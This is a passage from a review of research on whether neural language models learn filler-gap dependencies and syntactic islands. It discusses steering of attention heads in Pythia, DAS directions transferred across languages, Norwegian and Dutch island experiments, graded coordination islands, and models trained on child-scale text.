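The LSTM's low score for islands seems to conflict with Wilcox and colleagues' finding that the same network had learned most of the islands they tested, but the methods differ. BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which can have quite different word orders, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?", so a low score could reflect how common each word order is. Later models have improved, but islands are still among the harder categories. In the results that Graichen and colleagues collected up to July 2025, the median score for islands was below 75%, while every kind of agreement had a median above 85%.

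Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 in Pythia 1B by a number between 0.8 and 1.5, changing nothing else. They used only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens, because a difference in length can distort the comparison. Strengthening the heads improved scores on the filler-gap sets, except where scores were already near the maximum. In all but one of the sets with room to improve, the score rose steadily as the multiplier increased from 0.8 to 1.5. The improvements extended to gaps in subject position, gaps after prepositions and long dependencies, although the researchers had found the heads using object gaps.

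Other categories also improved noticeably, including islands, quantifiers and the licensing of words such as "any". Subject-verb agreement did too, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The author next to the senators is good". Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may help with hierarchical dependencies in general.

That would be compatible with Boguraev and colleagues' finding that directions for fillers had little effect on agreement. An attention head that copies information from an earlier word to the verb could carry a filler signal in one sentence and the subject's number in another.

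The improvement on islands is harder to interpret. In "Which is John fixing bikes?", a stronger filler signal should make "bikes" more surprising even if the model has learned nothing about islands. The scores for "any" also improved, which is strange because the patching experiments had found no common mechanism for it. Strengthening three randomly chosen heads would have been a useful comparison, because a change that sharpens the model's predictions in general could also raise many scores.

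BLiMP is only a partly independent test, because Kumon and Yanaka generated their own sentences by extending BLiMP's scripts, and the two sets share much of their vocabulary. But they also found similar trends on SyntaxGym, a smaller benchmark. They then strengthened the corresponding heads in a version of Gemma 3 1B and tested it on HANS, which measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another that shares its words. Accuracy rose slightly, from 52.3% to 54.9%; guessing would score 50%.

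### Learned directions and unseen words

Kumon and Yanaka then trained DAS directions on their own sentences, leaving out one construction at a time as Boguraev and colleagues had done. The directions failed on the test set with unseen vocabulary and a different template, while activation patching gave similar results on both test sets. Changing the learning rate or the length of training made little difference. Kumon and Yanaka concluded that the directions had probably overfitted, picking up features of the training sentences instead of the dependency.

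DAS also made the mechanism seem to depend more on the later layers than it did. When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to the combined output of a layer's attention heads, it found smaller effects than patching did, even with familiar vocabulary, and the shortfall was greatest in the early and middle layers. DAS came closer to patching when they applied it to one head at a time.

This is a serious problem for DAS, but the harder test set changed the words before the gap, the words after it and the template all at once. The failure therefore doesn't show whether a direction depends on the training vocabulary, the sentence frame or the words it learned to predict. Kumon and Yanaka's objection to the 2025 comparison between people and things was only that some of the words to be predicted were the same for both.

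Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, identified another problem with the size of DAS scores. Swapping only the part of a vector that lies along one direction often changes the prediction more than swapping the whole vector does. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If swapping the whole vector changes the log odds by 4, swapping the part along one direction can change them by 6 only if swapping the rest changes them by −2. Training DAS favors such directions because it aims to make the new word as probable as possible.

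On the *CausalGym* benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-vector patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole vector, changing nothing else, most of the difference disappeared. They also found that the benchmark's code had swapped two sets of word positions, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. After they fixed this, linear probes did almost as well as whole-vector patching on those tasks. DAS still had the highest scores, but its published lead over the probes was partly due to the error.

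This is another reason to rely on transfer rather than the size of the scores in the Pythia experiments. Dividing each score by the effect of whole-vector patching on the same sentences would make the comparisons fairer. It might also clarify the animacy results. If swapping whole vectors had less effect in sentences about things, the sentences, rather than the direction, would explain some of the apparent weakness of transfer from people to things.

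### Moving a direction into another language

The reply from Boguraev and colleagues is part of a larger study of fifteen languages that also covers number agreement and the gender of pronouns. They tested filler-gap dependencies using embedded questions in English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. They used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Two, mGPT and Tiny Aya, are explicitly multilingual, and the other two, both versions of Llama 3.2, are general models that can handle several languages.

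The sentences were close translations of one another. In English, "I know what she saw" should continue with a full stop and "I know that she saw" with "the". The Italian versions begin "So cosa lei vide" and "So che lei vide". German and Dutch put the verb last in these clauses, so the first sign of a gap is a verb with no object before it. "Ich weiß, was sie" ("I know what she") continues with "sah" ("saw"), while "Ich weiß, dass sie" ("I know that she") continues with the object, "das" ("that").

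Each direction was learned in one language and tested in the others. Two controls measured how specific the directions were. One used arbitrary next words, as in *CausalGym*. The other applied the filler-gap directions to sentences that test grammatical agreement.

The directions transferred to other languages, where their effect at the filler, the subject and the verb was reliably larger than in either control in all four models. A direction learned from English therefore works to some extent in Bulgarian, which has a different alphabet.

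Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev and colleagues took a measure of typological distance from a database of grammatical features, such as word order. When the distance increased by one standard deviation, MAX ODDS fell by 0.54 at the filler, 0.78 at the subject and 1.04 at the verb. Model size had no reliable effect.

Transfer was no stronger within a language family than across all the languages. This can be consistent with the effect of typological distance, because related languages can differ in their syntax. German, for instance, puts the verb last in an embedded clause, unlike English. The sample is also small, with three Germanic, two Romance and two Slavic languages, all Indo-European, so it could easily have missed a modest family effect.

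The effect of distance between languages might come from vocabulary rather than syntax, because languages with similar grammars also tend to share related words and tokens. Boguraev and colleagues found that these measures of similarity were strongly correlated, and they had too few languages to separate their effects.

The amount of training text also didn't explain much. In the English study, common constructions had tended to supply transfer and rare ones to receive it. In mGPT, the correlation between the amount of text in a language and how well its filler-gap directions worked in other languages was only 0.36, with just seven languages. Languages similar to many of the others tended both to supply and to receive more transfer.

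### How much of the objection this answers

To address the criticism about output words, Boguraev and colleagues repeated the tests with new continuations. After "I know what she saw", they measured the probability of a comma instead of a full stop, and after "I know that she saw", they measured the probability of "a" instead of "the". If a direction only made a full stop more likely, it should no longer work.

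The new words still gave reliably larger effects than the agreement sentences in all twelve comparisons (four models at three positions), but reliably larger effects than the arbitrary words in only four. Three of those four were at the verb, in every model except mGPT, and the other was at the subject in the smaller Llama model. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small number of languages and to their scaling, which divided each score by the direction's effect in its own language. That effect was especially large for filler-gap sentences.

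The reply partly answers the objection about output words. Near the gap, in three of the four models, the directions do more than favour the particular words they were trained to predict. Earlier in the sentence, the evidence for this is weak. The change in words was also small, because a comma and a full stop are both punctuation marks that can follow a complete clause, and the German and Dutch examples changed only one of their two continuations.

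The reply provides less evidence about unseen vocabulary before the gap, because this control kept the same contexts and templates, whereas Kumon and Yanaka's test changed everything. Moving to another language replaces nearly all the words, which is in one way a harder test than using new English words. But a multilingual model may represent "what" and "cosa" almost identically because they are translations, and the sentences matched word for word as far as the grammars allowed. Boguraev and colleagues argue that translation alone would not make transfer depend on typological distance. But typologically closer languages also tend to share more vocabulary, so the argument is suggestive at best. A better test would be to learn a direction from "I know what she saw" and apply it to sentences in another language with different subjects, verbs and structures.

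The study does not repeat the comparison between people and things, or test transfer between constructions. The Russian example uses "кого" ("whom") where the other languages use "what", presumably because the Russian word for "what" can also mean "that". Transfer into Russian may therefore involve a change from things to people, but because the language changes too, it can't show whether the English signal depends on animacy.

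It also leaves open whether different languages use the same heads. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied this for subject-verb agreement, using activation patching in 29 languages and six models. Each model received a prompt such as "Conjugation of the verb", followed by the verb and a pronoun, and the researchers patched one head at a time between prompts with different pronouns. Languages whose verbs change with the subject tended to rely on the same heads, which attended to the prompt in similar ways. English fit this pattern only partly, but came closer in the third person singular, where its verbs do change.

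This makes it more plausible that the languages in Boguraev and colleagues' study share components as well as directions. But agreement is not a filler-gap dependency, and conjugating a verb on request is quite different from understanding a sentence. Patching single attention heads in the Italian or Bulgarian questions would test directly whether the languages share components, without training any directions.

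## Islands that vary by language and by wording

A model can do well on simple gaps by predicting a missing phrase somewhere after "what" or "who". Islands are a stricter test because the model must also learn where gaps are forbidden, which varies between languages and even between similar sentences. Norwegian speakers accept gaps inside some embedded questions where English speakers reject them. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw __" but not "I know what she hates art and loves __", although both gaps are in the second half of a coordination.

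### Why test Norwegian?

Wilcox and colleagues' English networks predicted fewer gaps inside islands, which suggests that they had learned the constraints from text. But such networks might be unable to connect a filler to a gap inside certain kinds of clause, whatever text they are trained on. Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues pointed out in *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian* (2023) that a language with fewer islands could help rule out this explanation.

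Norwegian is a good language to compare with English because the two are so similar. Both languages forbid gaps inside subjects and time clauses. But "Those are the students that I don't know where __ come from", which is bad in English, is fine when translated word for word into Norwegian.

Kobzeva and colleagues trained three LSTMs on Norwegian Wikipedia, differing only in their random starting settings, and compared one of them with the English Gulordava model. In the Norwegian model, a filler made an object inside a "whether" clause more surprising, by about as much as in a "that" clause, but it had no such effect in the English model. The two networks had the same design and training procedure and were trained on similar amounts of encyclopedia text, so the difference must have come from the language. The researchers concluded that networks can learn from text which clauses are islands.

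### Four experiments in two languages

Two years later, the same researchers ran a larger comparison and were less optimistic (Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, 2025, *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models*). They tested an LSTM and a small GPT-2 model for each language. The Norwegian models had trained on 113 million tokens of Wikipedia and the English ones, which included the Gulordava LSTM, on 90 million.

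They used the four-sentence test and reported its two halves separately. Each experiment had 50 sets of sentences, with questions in both languages and relative clauses in Norwegian only. (English "that" introduces both relative clauses and ordinary ones, so it is hard to write a version that clearly has no filler.)

The first experiment put up to four extra clauses between the filler and the gap. The longest sentences were like this one:

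- He knows what she thought the parents found out the school suspected the teacher knew the student used __ on the exam.

All the models had learned the dependency within a single clause. In sentences like the one above, the effects generally persisted up to the fourth clause but shrank, more quickly in GPT-2. In Kobzeva and colleagues' earlier LSTMs, the filled-gap effect for similar questions fell from 2.8 bits with one clause to 0.8 bits with five.

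Adding "that" to each clause ("she thought that the parents found out that ...") made the effects drop with nearly every clause, and in most cases they had disappeared by the third. People don't seem to have this problem. Ritchart and colleagues found in 2016 that "that" did not lower ratings of dependencies with two levels of embedding, although it is an assumption that the same holds at greater depths. Wilcox and colleagues had left "that" out of their long sentences, so their results may have made the networks' knowledge look more general than it was.

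The second experiment tested subject islands, as in "She discovered what the information in __ will confirm the suspicion during the trial." The comparison sentence, "She discovered what he believed __ will confirm the suspicion during the trial," has a gap in place of the whole subject. In every model, both effects were reliably smaller inside the island, by 1.9 to 7.2 bits. By the stricter absolute standard, the models failed about half of the comparisons.

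This experiment doesn't show that the models treat subjects differently from objects, because its control sentences had no gap inside a noun phrase. In 2018, the Gulordava model resisted such gaps in both subjects and objects, and it might still be doing so here.

### Gaps inside embedded questions

The third experiment tested "whether" clauses again, with sentences such as "He knows what the professor could tell whether the student used __ on the exam." The table shows how much smaller each effect was than in the same sentence with "that". A negative number means the effect was larger after "whether".

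| Model | Drop in filled-gap effect | Drop in unlicensed-gap effect |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 0.4 bits | 0.5 bits |
| English GPT-2 | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Norwegian LSTM | −0.4 bits | −0.05 bits (not reliable) |
| Norwegian GPT-2 | −0.5 bits | −0.3 bits |

The languages clearly differ in the expected direction. In English, the unlicensed-gap effect after "that" was only about 1 bit, so the small drop with "whether" removed roughly half of it. Both effects remained above zero in the English GPT-2. Norwegian relative clauses gave similar results to Norwegian questions.

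In the fourth experiment, the embedded question began with "where", "when", "how" or "why", and the gap was its subject:

- He found out what they confirmed when __ is scheduled.

The Norwegian equivalent is acceptable. The English sentence breaks two rules, because the gap is inside an embedded question and directly follows the word that introduces the clause.

In the Norwegian LSTM, the unlicensed-gap effect was about as large as in a "that" clause. In the Norwegian GPT-2, it was 2 bits smaller for questions and 3 bits smaller for relative clauses, but still above zero. The filled-gap effect nearly vanished in both models. Kobzeva and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models can accept a gap in these clauses without predicting one, since the filler's gap may still come later.

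The English models were too permissive about gaps that English does not allow. Their unlicensed-gap effect was about 2 bits smaller than in "He found out what they confirmed __ is scheduled", but the remaining effect of about 1 bit means that the filler still made a gap about twice as probable. Kobzeva and colleagues count this as a failure because the effect was as large as the one for grammatical gaps after "that" in the third experiment.

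That comparison makes the failure look worse than it is, since the models already had trouble with "that". The sentence can also be read another way, because "He found out what they confirmed" is complete by itself, with a gap after "confirmed", so "when" could begin a time clause. In the version without a filler, "He found out that they confirmed when", "when" has to begin a question. The models' predictions after "when" might therefore differ between the two versions for reasons unrelated to a gap there.

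### Thirty-three sentences

To find out how the Norwegian models learned that embedded questions are not islands, Kobzeva and colleagues searched the training text for verbs that can introduce a question, with a word such as "where" or "whether" attached. They found 42,482 candidate sentences and checked 6,400 by hand. These contained 5,688 embedded questions, of which only 33 (0.6%) had a gap whose filler was outside the question. If the sample was typical, all the candidates would contain about 220 such questions.

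Thirty of the 33 examples were relative clauses, such as "traditional knowledge that one can hardly say when __ arose". The other three were topicalisations. None was a question, yet the models allowed gaps for question words almost as readily as for relative clauses. Kobzeva and colleagues suggest that the models applied what they had learned from relative clauses to questions.

This would be a notable case of transfer between constructions. Howitt and colleagues did not find such transfer when they added clefts to an English network's training text, but the two results are compatible. Questions and relative clauses are both common, whereas their network had been trained on few clefts or topicalisations, so it may have had too little evidence to connect them with other constructions.

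The evidence for transfer is indirect, though. The 85% of candidates that nobody checked could include some questions with such gaps. Kobzeva and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have relied on something simpler. The Norwegian word for "whether", "om", can also mean "about", "around" or "during", so it appears in many more contexts than the English word. The researchers propose retraining the models on text without these other uses. Retraining them without relative clauses that have gaps inside embedded questions would test for transfer directly.

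### What the failures show about learning

Kobzeva and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support the claim that filler-gap dependencies and islands can be learned without biases specific to language. Their models learned too narrow a rule for long dependencies with "that" and too broad a rule for some English islands, and innate biases are supposed to prevent both kinds of error.

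This is a reasonable but limited conclusion about the burden of proof. As with Lan and colleagues' networks, failure doesn't show that every general learner would fail, and the researchers accept that a different design or training objective might do better. They doubt that speech to children would help much, because it has no more sentences with many clauses than Wikipedia does. For English islands, the only direct evidence in any text is the absence of certain gaps.

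The difference between the two languages is better established than the failures, but it doesn't favour either side, because linguists who believe in innate grammar also think that children learn from their input whether embedded questions are islands. In some versions of the theory, the child is born with a short list of options and needs only a few examples to choose one. Kobzeva and Kush's learner, which had strong built-in assumptions about sentence structure, needed only around 20 relevant examples in text written for children. The networks had no such assumptions but read 28 times as much text.

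### A failure in Dutch

Dutch embedded questions are islands, as in English, but an LSTM did not learn this. *The Learnability of the Wh-Island Constraint in Dutch* (Suijkerbuijk, de Swart and Frank, 2023) tested 64 Dutch speakers and the LSTM, which was trained on about 9 million sentences from the web, on the same sentences. Adding a filler made a gap more acceptable to the speakers in an ordinary clause but less acceptable inside a "whether" clause. In the LSTM, a filler lowered surprisal after the gap by 0.8 in an ordinary clause and by 0.6 inside a "whether" clause, which was not a reliable difference.

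The network still retained information about earlier words inside the island. Both it and the speakers detected when "him" or "her" did not match the gender of an earlier noun equally well inside and outside the island.

Still, 0.8 is a weak effect for a permitted gap, which leaves little room for a drop. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues' sentences also had three levels of embedding, and the web text probably contained fewer complex sentences than Wikipedia. Another possible cause is word order, since the gap in a Dutch embedded clause comes before the verb rather than after it. *The success of Neural Language Models on syntactic island effects* (Suijkerbuijk, 2025), a follow-up talk, again reported sensitivity to these islands in English but not in Dutch. Success with English is therefore weak evidence about learning in general.

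### Why "looked down and saw" is different

Ross already knew of exceptions to his constraint on coordination, such as "What did Alex run to the store and buy __?" In *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025) measured how much such questions vary in acceptability. They wrote 46 sentences with two joined verb phrases, such as "She woke up and thought of a great solution", and turned each into a question about the object of the second verb. They recruited 442 English speakers for four experiments, and about 20 judged each item in each task.

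Their explanation is that "and" usually presents two events as equally important, which clashes with a question because a question makes part of one event more important than the rest. There is no clash if both verbs describe a single event, as in "looked down and saw", especially if the second verb expresses the main point.

They tested this by using judgements of the plain sentences to predict the ratings of the questions. Some participants decided whether each sentence described one event or two. Others rated negated versions, because "and" sounds natural under negation when the sentence describes one event ("She didn't wake up and think of a great solution"), whereas two separate events normally need "or" ("She doesn't like to drink gin or eat steak"). The two measures were strongly correlated (0.77). Another group chose which half of each sentence expressed the main idea. Questions got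 higher ratings when the sentence seemed to describe one event and when the second half seemed more important. Neither factor predicted the ratings of the plain sentences, so implausible sentences alone did not explain the bad questions.

Only the final experiment manipulated these factors. Before each question, participants read the negated sentence with "and", which encourages a single-event reading. Their ratings were half a point higher on a seven-point scale than those of people who had not seen it. Putting the relevant phrase in capital letters added another 0.44 points.

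The effect of the capitals is more convincing than the first increase because the words were identical in both conditions. The first increase could have come from reading the content in advance, which would make almost any awkward question easier to understand.

### Twenty-five models and the same sentences

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) used these ratings to test language models. They embedded the questions, so that "What did she bake cookies and win?" became "I know what she baked cookies and won". They kept only items with "what" and nothing after the gap, which left 33 templates, and generated 400 sentence pairs from each. They calculated the wh-licensing interaction for 25 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen2 and Gemma 2), with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

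The correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. These are examples from three of the smaller models:

| I know what she ... | Human rating (1 to 7) | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw __ | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got __ | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| drove to the market and bought __ | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
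| cooked dinner and read __ | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| ate candy and developed __ | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| picked strawberries and wrote __ | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

(These items come from a set of 16 that Boguraev and Mahowald chose partly because people and models agreed on them, so they make the match look closer than it is overall.)

The results weaken Chaves's objection that networks learn islands but not their exceptions, since even GPT-2, which is nearly as old as the LSTMs he tested, had learned many of the exceptions for coordination. All 25 models were trained on more text than a child hears, so Boguraev and Mahowald are cautious about the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

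A simple rule could explain much of the agreement. In the set of 16 items, the first verb has no object in all eight good items, as in "looked down", but has one in all eight bad items, as in "baked cookies". Fergus and colleagues had also found that questions got higher ratings when the first verb had no object. A model would do well on these sentences, without any knowledge of events, if it stopped predicting a gap after "what" was followed by a verb and its object.

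### The usual mechanism, working by degrees

Next, Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS, the method from the earlier Pythia experiments, on three of the models. They learned directions from ordinary embedded questions, using pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", and applied them to coordinations such as "I saw what she went back and got". They did this for whole layers, attention heads and MLP blocks. To check that the directions did more than separate two kinds of sentence, they also trained a version of each with the correct next words swapped and subtracted that version's effect.

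The directions worked on the good coordinations, and their effect shrank as the model's score for a sentence fell. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models process these gaps with the usual filler-gap mechanism, which islands block to varying degrees.

The success with good coordinations is more informative than the failure with bad ones, because a model could have learned phrases like "go back and get" separately. The failure was almost inevitable. If "what" hardly changes a model's prediction after "baked cookies and won", copying the signal for "what" into that sentence is unlikely to change the prediction much either. The mechanism may have been blocked, or the model may never have applied it to that gap.

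To look for the block itself, they learned another set of directions from pairs in which both sentences had a filler:

- Source: I saw what she looked down and saw
- Base: I saw what she baked cookies and won

The intervention is meant to make the model predict a full stop in the second sentence, as if the gap were acceptable. Boguraev and Mahowald trained the directions on six good and six bad coordinations at a time and tested them on the remaining two of each. The directions worked on the new items. Coordinations of intermediate acceptability also tended to fall between the two extremes on these directions, although most were not used in training. Boguraev and Mahowald call the mechanism a "drawbridge", which can be partly open.

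The effect was predicted to appear mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether the gap is acceptable, but it began at the first verb. In GPT-2 it was strong from the words after the first verb onwards, while in Pythia and Qwen2 it was mostly weak until the second verb. The first half of the sentence evidently contains a lot of information, since a simple classifier given only the meanings of the words in the first verb phrase sorted all 16 items correctly. The absence of an object could also explain this result.

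### Two uses of "and"

To find out what these directions represent, Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 short fragments from Project Gutenberg books through GPT-2 and measured where each fell along the direction for "and" in layer 6.

Fragments near the good end included "crept up and stolen" and "men look up and see". Near the bad end were "meat and bread" and "books and papers". Words other than "and" followed a similar pattern, with "to" in purpose phrases at the good end and "or" and "nor" at the bad end.

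This led them to hypothesize that the meaning of "and" in English varies by degree. In "looked down and saw", they suggest, "and" is close in meaning to words that relate one action to another, such as "to" in "went to the store to buy". In "baked cookies and won", it only adds one thing to another.

Ross proposed that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy" and isn't really a coordination. Schmerling argued against this analysis in 1975. In 2002, Andrew Kehler proposed that gaps are possible in a coordination when its two halves describe a natural sequence or a cause and its effect, but not when they are merely parallel.

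Boguraev and Mahowald stress that the analysis is noisy and that they can't rule out simpler explanations. For example, the direction might represent which kind of word comes next. After "baked cookies and", another noun is likely ("baked cookies and cakes"), whereas after "looked down and" the next word is probably a verb. The Gutenberg fragments divide in much the same way, with mostly verbs around "and" at one end and nouns at the other.

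Kehler's account also fits the fragments better than it fits the test sentences. "Ate candy and developed" and "baked cookies and won" both seem to describe a cause and its effect, yet people rated them only 2.11 and 2.16. Items in which both verbs have objects but describe one event would help distinguish the explanations. The researchers also suggest a priming experiment to test whether people process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him" than like "drank whiskey and ate".

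### What graded islands mean for theories

Graded ratings don't refute a syntactic rule. If Ross was right that some apparent coordinations have a different structure, listeners may be unsure which structure they are hearing. An average rating of 4 could then mean that half of them applied the rule and half didn't. Similarly, a language model could have learned a strict rule and be uncertain about when it applies. Because the model predicts probabilities, we would expect graded scores whether or not it had learned such a rule.

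The case for syntax is strongest for subject islands. Cartner and colleagues found that the penalty for a gap inside a subject is similar in questions, relative clauses and topicalisation, despite their different purposes. In *Sluicing and subject islands*, Palaz, Bruening and Tollan (2025) found that the subject island effect disappears when most of a question is left unspoken, as in "A story about Greg annoyed John, but I don't know who else". This is hard to explain by meaning or importance alone, because the listener still has to understand the missing words. But many syntacticians accept that the weaker islands, including embedded questions, depend partly on meaning.

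The broadest evidence for discourse accounts comes from Cuneo and Goldberg (2023), *The discourse functions of grammatical constructions*. They tested 680 people on ten types of English sentence, each combined with three filler-gap constructions. Part of a sentence is in the background if the speaker takes it for granted, and negation is one way to detect this. "They didn't grumble Gabe ate the pies" still suggests that he ate them, more strongly than "They didn't say Gabe ate the pies" does. Gaps were less acceptable in clauses that were more in the background. Momma and Dillon object that this correlation does not establish a cause.

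Fergus and colleagues partly answer that objection, since they used capital letters to change only how prominent a phrase was. But the effect was less than half a point, while the best and worst questions in Boguraev and Mahowald's set of 16 were 4.4 points apart. A short context may not be enough to change how people understand a sentence, so the true effect could be larger. No experiment has yet established what causes most of the difference between "looked down and saw" and "picked strawberries and wrote".

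Processing accounts attribute islands to the effort of understanding complicated sentences. Their best evidence comes from reading experiments in which changing a single factor unrelated to structure made some island violations more acceptable and about as easy to read as ordinary gaps. Processing could also help to explain the coordinations. "What" cannot be the object of "went", so a reader of "what she went home and got" has no reason to connect the two. In "what she baked cookies and won", the reader may first connect "what" to "baked" and then have to abandon that reading. However, the Dutch speakers tested by Suijkerbuijk and colleagues kept track of gender inside an island without difficulty, so islands do not make people lose information in general.

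Norwegian is a problem for any account that doesn't allow for learned differences between languages. Embedded questions are about as complicated in Norwegian as in English, and there is no obvious reason why they should be less in the background. Kobzeva and colleagues' 33 examples included no questions, which discourse theorists could explain by saying that questions clash with background material more than relative clauses do. But Wikipedia contains few questions of any kind, and Norwegian speakers also accept such gaps in questions when asked to rate them.

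Boguraev and Mahowald's directions could make some of these disagreements easier to test. If capital letters in an earlier sentence moved "baked cookies and won" towards the good end, the mechanism would be sensitive to prominence as well as to the words on either side of "and". If a direction learned from coordination also made gaps inside subjects more acceptable to the model, the two islands would probably share a cause, at least in that model. So far, the researchers have applied the directions only to coordination in English.

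## Models trained on as much text as a child hears

The Pythia models, like the 25 models in the coordination study, were trained on far more text than any child hears, so their successes don't show how much text a learner needs. Three recent studies tested this by training models on much less text. All three mainly used networks with the GPT-2 design, but reached quite different conclusions about whether children need innate help.

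### How much children hear

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely, partly because the amount differs between families. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, use Hart and Risley's figures for American children. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses Gilkerson and colleagues' estimate of about 13,000 words a day. Yang and colleagues collected three estimates for age five.

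| Age | Words heard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2 to 18 million | Frank's monthly range, multiplied by 18 |
| 3 years | 10 to 33 million | Hart and Risley |
| 4 years | 19 million | Gilkerson and colleagues |
| 5 years | 6 to 60 million | Lowest and highest of the three estimates |

Large models are trained on far more text than a child hears. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) reports that BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and Chinchilla, a larger model, on 1.4 trillion. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 140,000 years to hear as many words as Chinchilla was trained on.

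The difference in the amount of text matters most for rare constructions. If a construction occurs once in every million words, Chinchilla's training data would contain it 1.4 million times, while a three-year-old would have heard it between 10 and 33 times. The model could learn the construction from examples of it, but the child might have to work it out from more common ones. A large model's success is therefore weak evidence that a child could learn the construction without innate biases.

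In BabyLM, a research challenge that began in 2023, entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers intended the larger amount to match the input of a child of about 12, although a child who heard 13,000 words a day would take 21 years to hear that many. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the current 100-million-word corpus. About 28% is transcribed talk with children, 26% children's books, 22% film subtitles and 15% Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation.

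A small corpus does not necessarily resemble what a child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that researchers don't agree on what a realistic mixture would be, and that the transcripts include the children's own speech. They also object that training usually involves several passes through the corpus, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Since 2025, the challenge has limited entries to about ten passes. Choshen and colleagues accept that a child's memory may repeat some of what the child hears, but not all of it hundreds of times.

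### Which tests the small models passed

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: How BabyLMs Learn Filler-Gap Dependencies*, used the four-sentence test on models trained on this much text. (Perkins, Feldman and Lidz's *Mind the Gap*, on infants, is a different work.) They trained one GPT-2 model on 10 million words of BabyLM text and another on 100 million. They also tested two entries from the 2024 challenge: ConcreteGPT, trained on 10 million words with concrete language placed before abstract language, and BabbleGPT, trained on 100 million words converted from spelling into streams of speech sounds. For comparison, they tested the ordinary GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

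The items came in five sets of 20. Two sets tested gap distance by varying the length of a relative clause before an object gap or a gap after a preposition. One tested double gaps, as in "James realized what __ chased __ through the yard". The other two put a gap inside a "whether" clause or an adjunct beginning with a word such as "while".

Chang and colleagues calculated the licensing score, then applied Ozaki and colleagues' flip test and comparison of grammatical and ungrammatical versions. In the table, "no island effect" means the model responded to the filler but treated the island much like an ordinary clause.

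| Model | Licensing score | Flip test near the gap | Grammatical versions less surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10 million words | Nothing | "Whether" sentences, no island effect | Double gaps, "whether" islands |
| ConcreteGPT, 10 million | "Whether" sentences, no island effect | "Whether" sentences, no island effect | Double gaps, both islands |
| GPT-2, 100 million | Object gaps, double gaps in part, "whether" islands; adjunct sentences, no island effect | Object gaps, "whether" islands; adjunct sentences, no island effect | Double gaps, both islands |
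| BabbleGPT, 100 million | Object gaps; both kinds of island sentence, no island effect | Both islands | All except gaps after a preposition |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | Both gap positions, double gaps in part, "whether" islands, most adjunct islands | Both gap positions, "whether" islands, adjunct islands in part | All |

Double gaps count as "in part" because the models' surprisal rose when a filler had no gap but did not reliably rise when there was a second gap. Even the ordinary GPT-2 failed the second-gap test, although two LSTMs had passed a similar one in 2018.

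The effect sizes are more informative than the passes and failures. At an ordinary object gap, a filler lowered surprisal by 2.4 bits in the standard GPT-2, by 0.6 bits in the 100-million-word model and not at all in the 10-million-word model. This means a filler made a gap roughly five times as probable in the first model and one and a half times as probable in the second. In the smallest model, a filler raised the surprisal of an object by 0.3 bits, so the model had begun to learn that a filler needs a gap, but not the reverse. Howitt and colleagues' LSTM showed the opposite pattern with topicalisation.

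BabbleGPT's results for islands seem to contradict each other, probably because the island part of the flip test compares only sentences that have both a filler and a gap, and so doesn't subtract the difficulty of the clause itself. Some of the test sentences contain phrases like "the student claimed whether his friend lost", which are odd with or without a filler, so a model could assign them high surprisal without having learned anything about islands. The licensing score does subtract this difficulty, and by that score BabbleGPT had learned neither island. Only the 100-million-word GPT-2 had learned the "whether" island, and only when Chang and colleagues averaged surprisal over the whole clause.

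Twenty items per set is also few, so some of the failures may be effects too small to detect.

When trained longer, for 15 or 20 passes through the text, the models improved on some tests and got worse on others. Models trained only on the child-oriented part of the corpus did about as well as the earlier models on the grammaticality comparison and somewhat worse on islands.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses to each corpus. The smaller corpus already had 4,145 such sentences and the larger one 20,115. The 100-million-word model then passed the flip test for adjunct islands but still failed on the licensing score. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack biases that children have. But the added sentences could hardly have helped much, because none of them contained a filler, so they gave the models no examples of where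 a filler's gap can or cannot be.

### From 1 million words to 100 million

Comparing only two amounts of training text makes it hard to tell when a model begins to learn the dependency. Desai and Nair followed a single BabyLM model with the GPT-2 design through 19 versions, saved after 1 million to 100 million words of its first pass through the corpus.

They used DAS, the method from the Pythia experiments, to learn directions from questions such as "Who did the teacher like" and topicalisations such as "Actually, the author the teacher liked". Other versions had inanimate fillers, such as "what" and "the book". They tested each direction on new sentences of the same construction and on sentences of the other construction.

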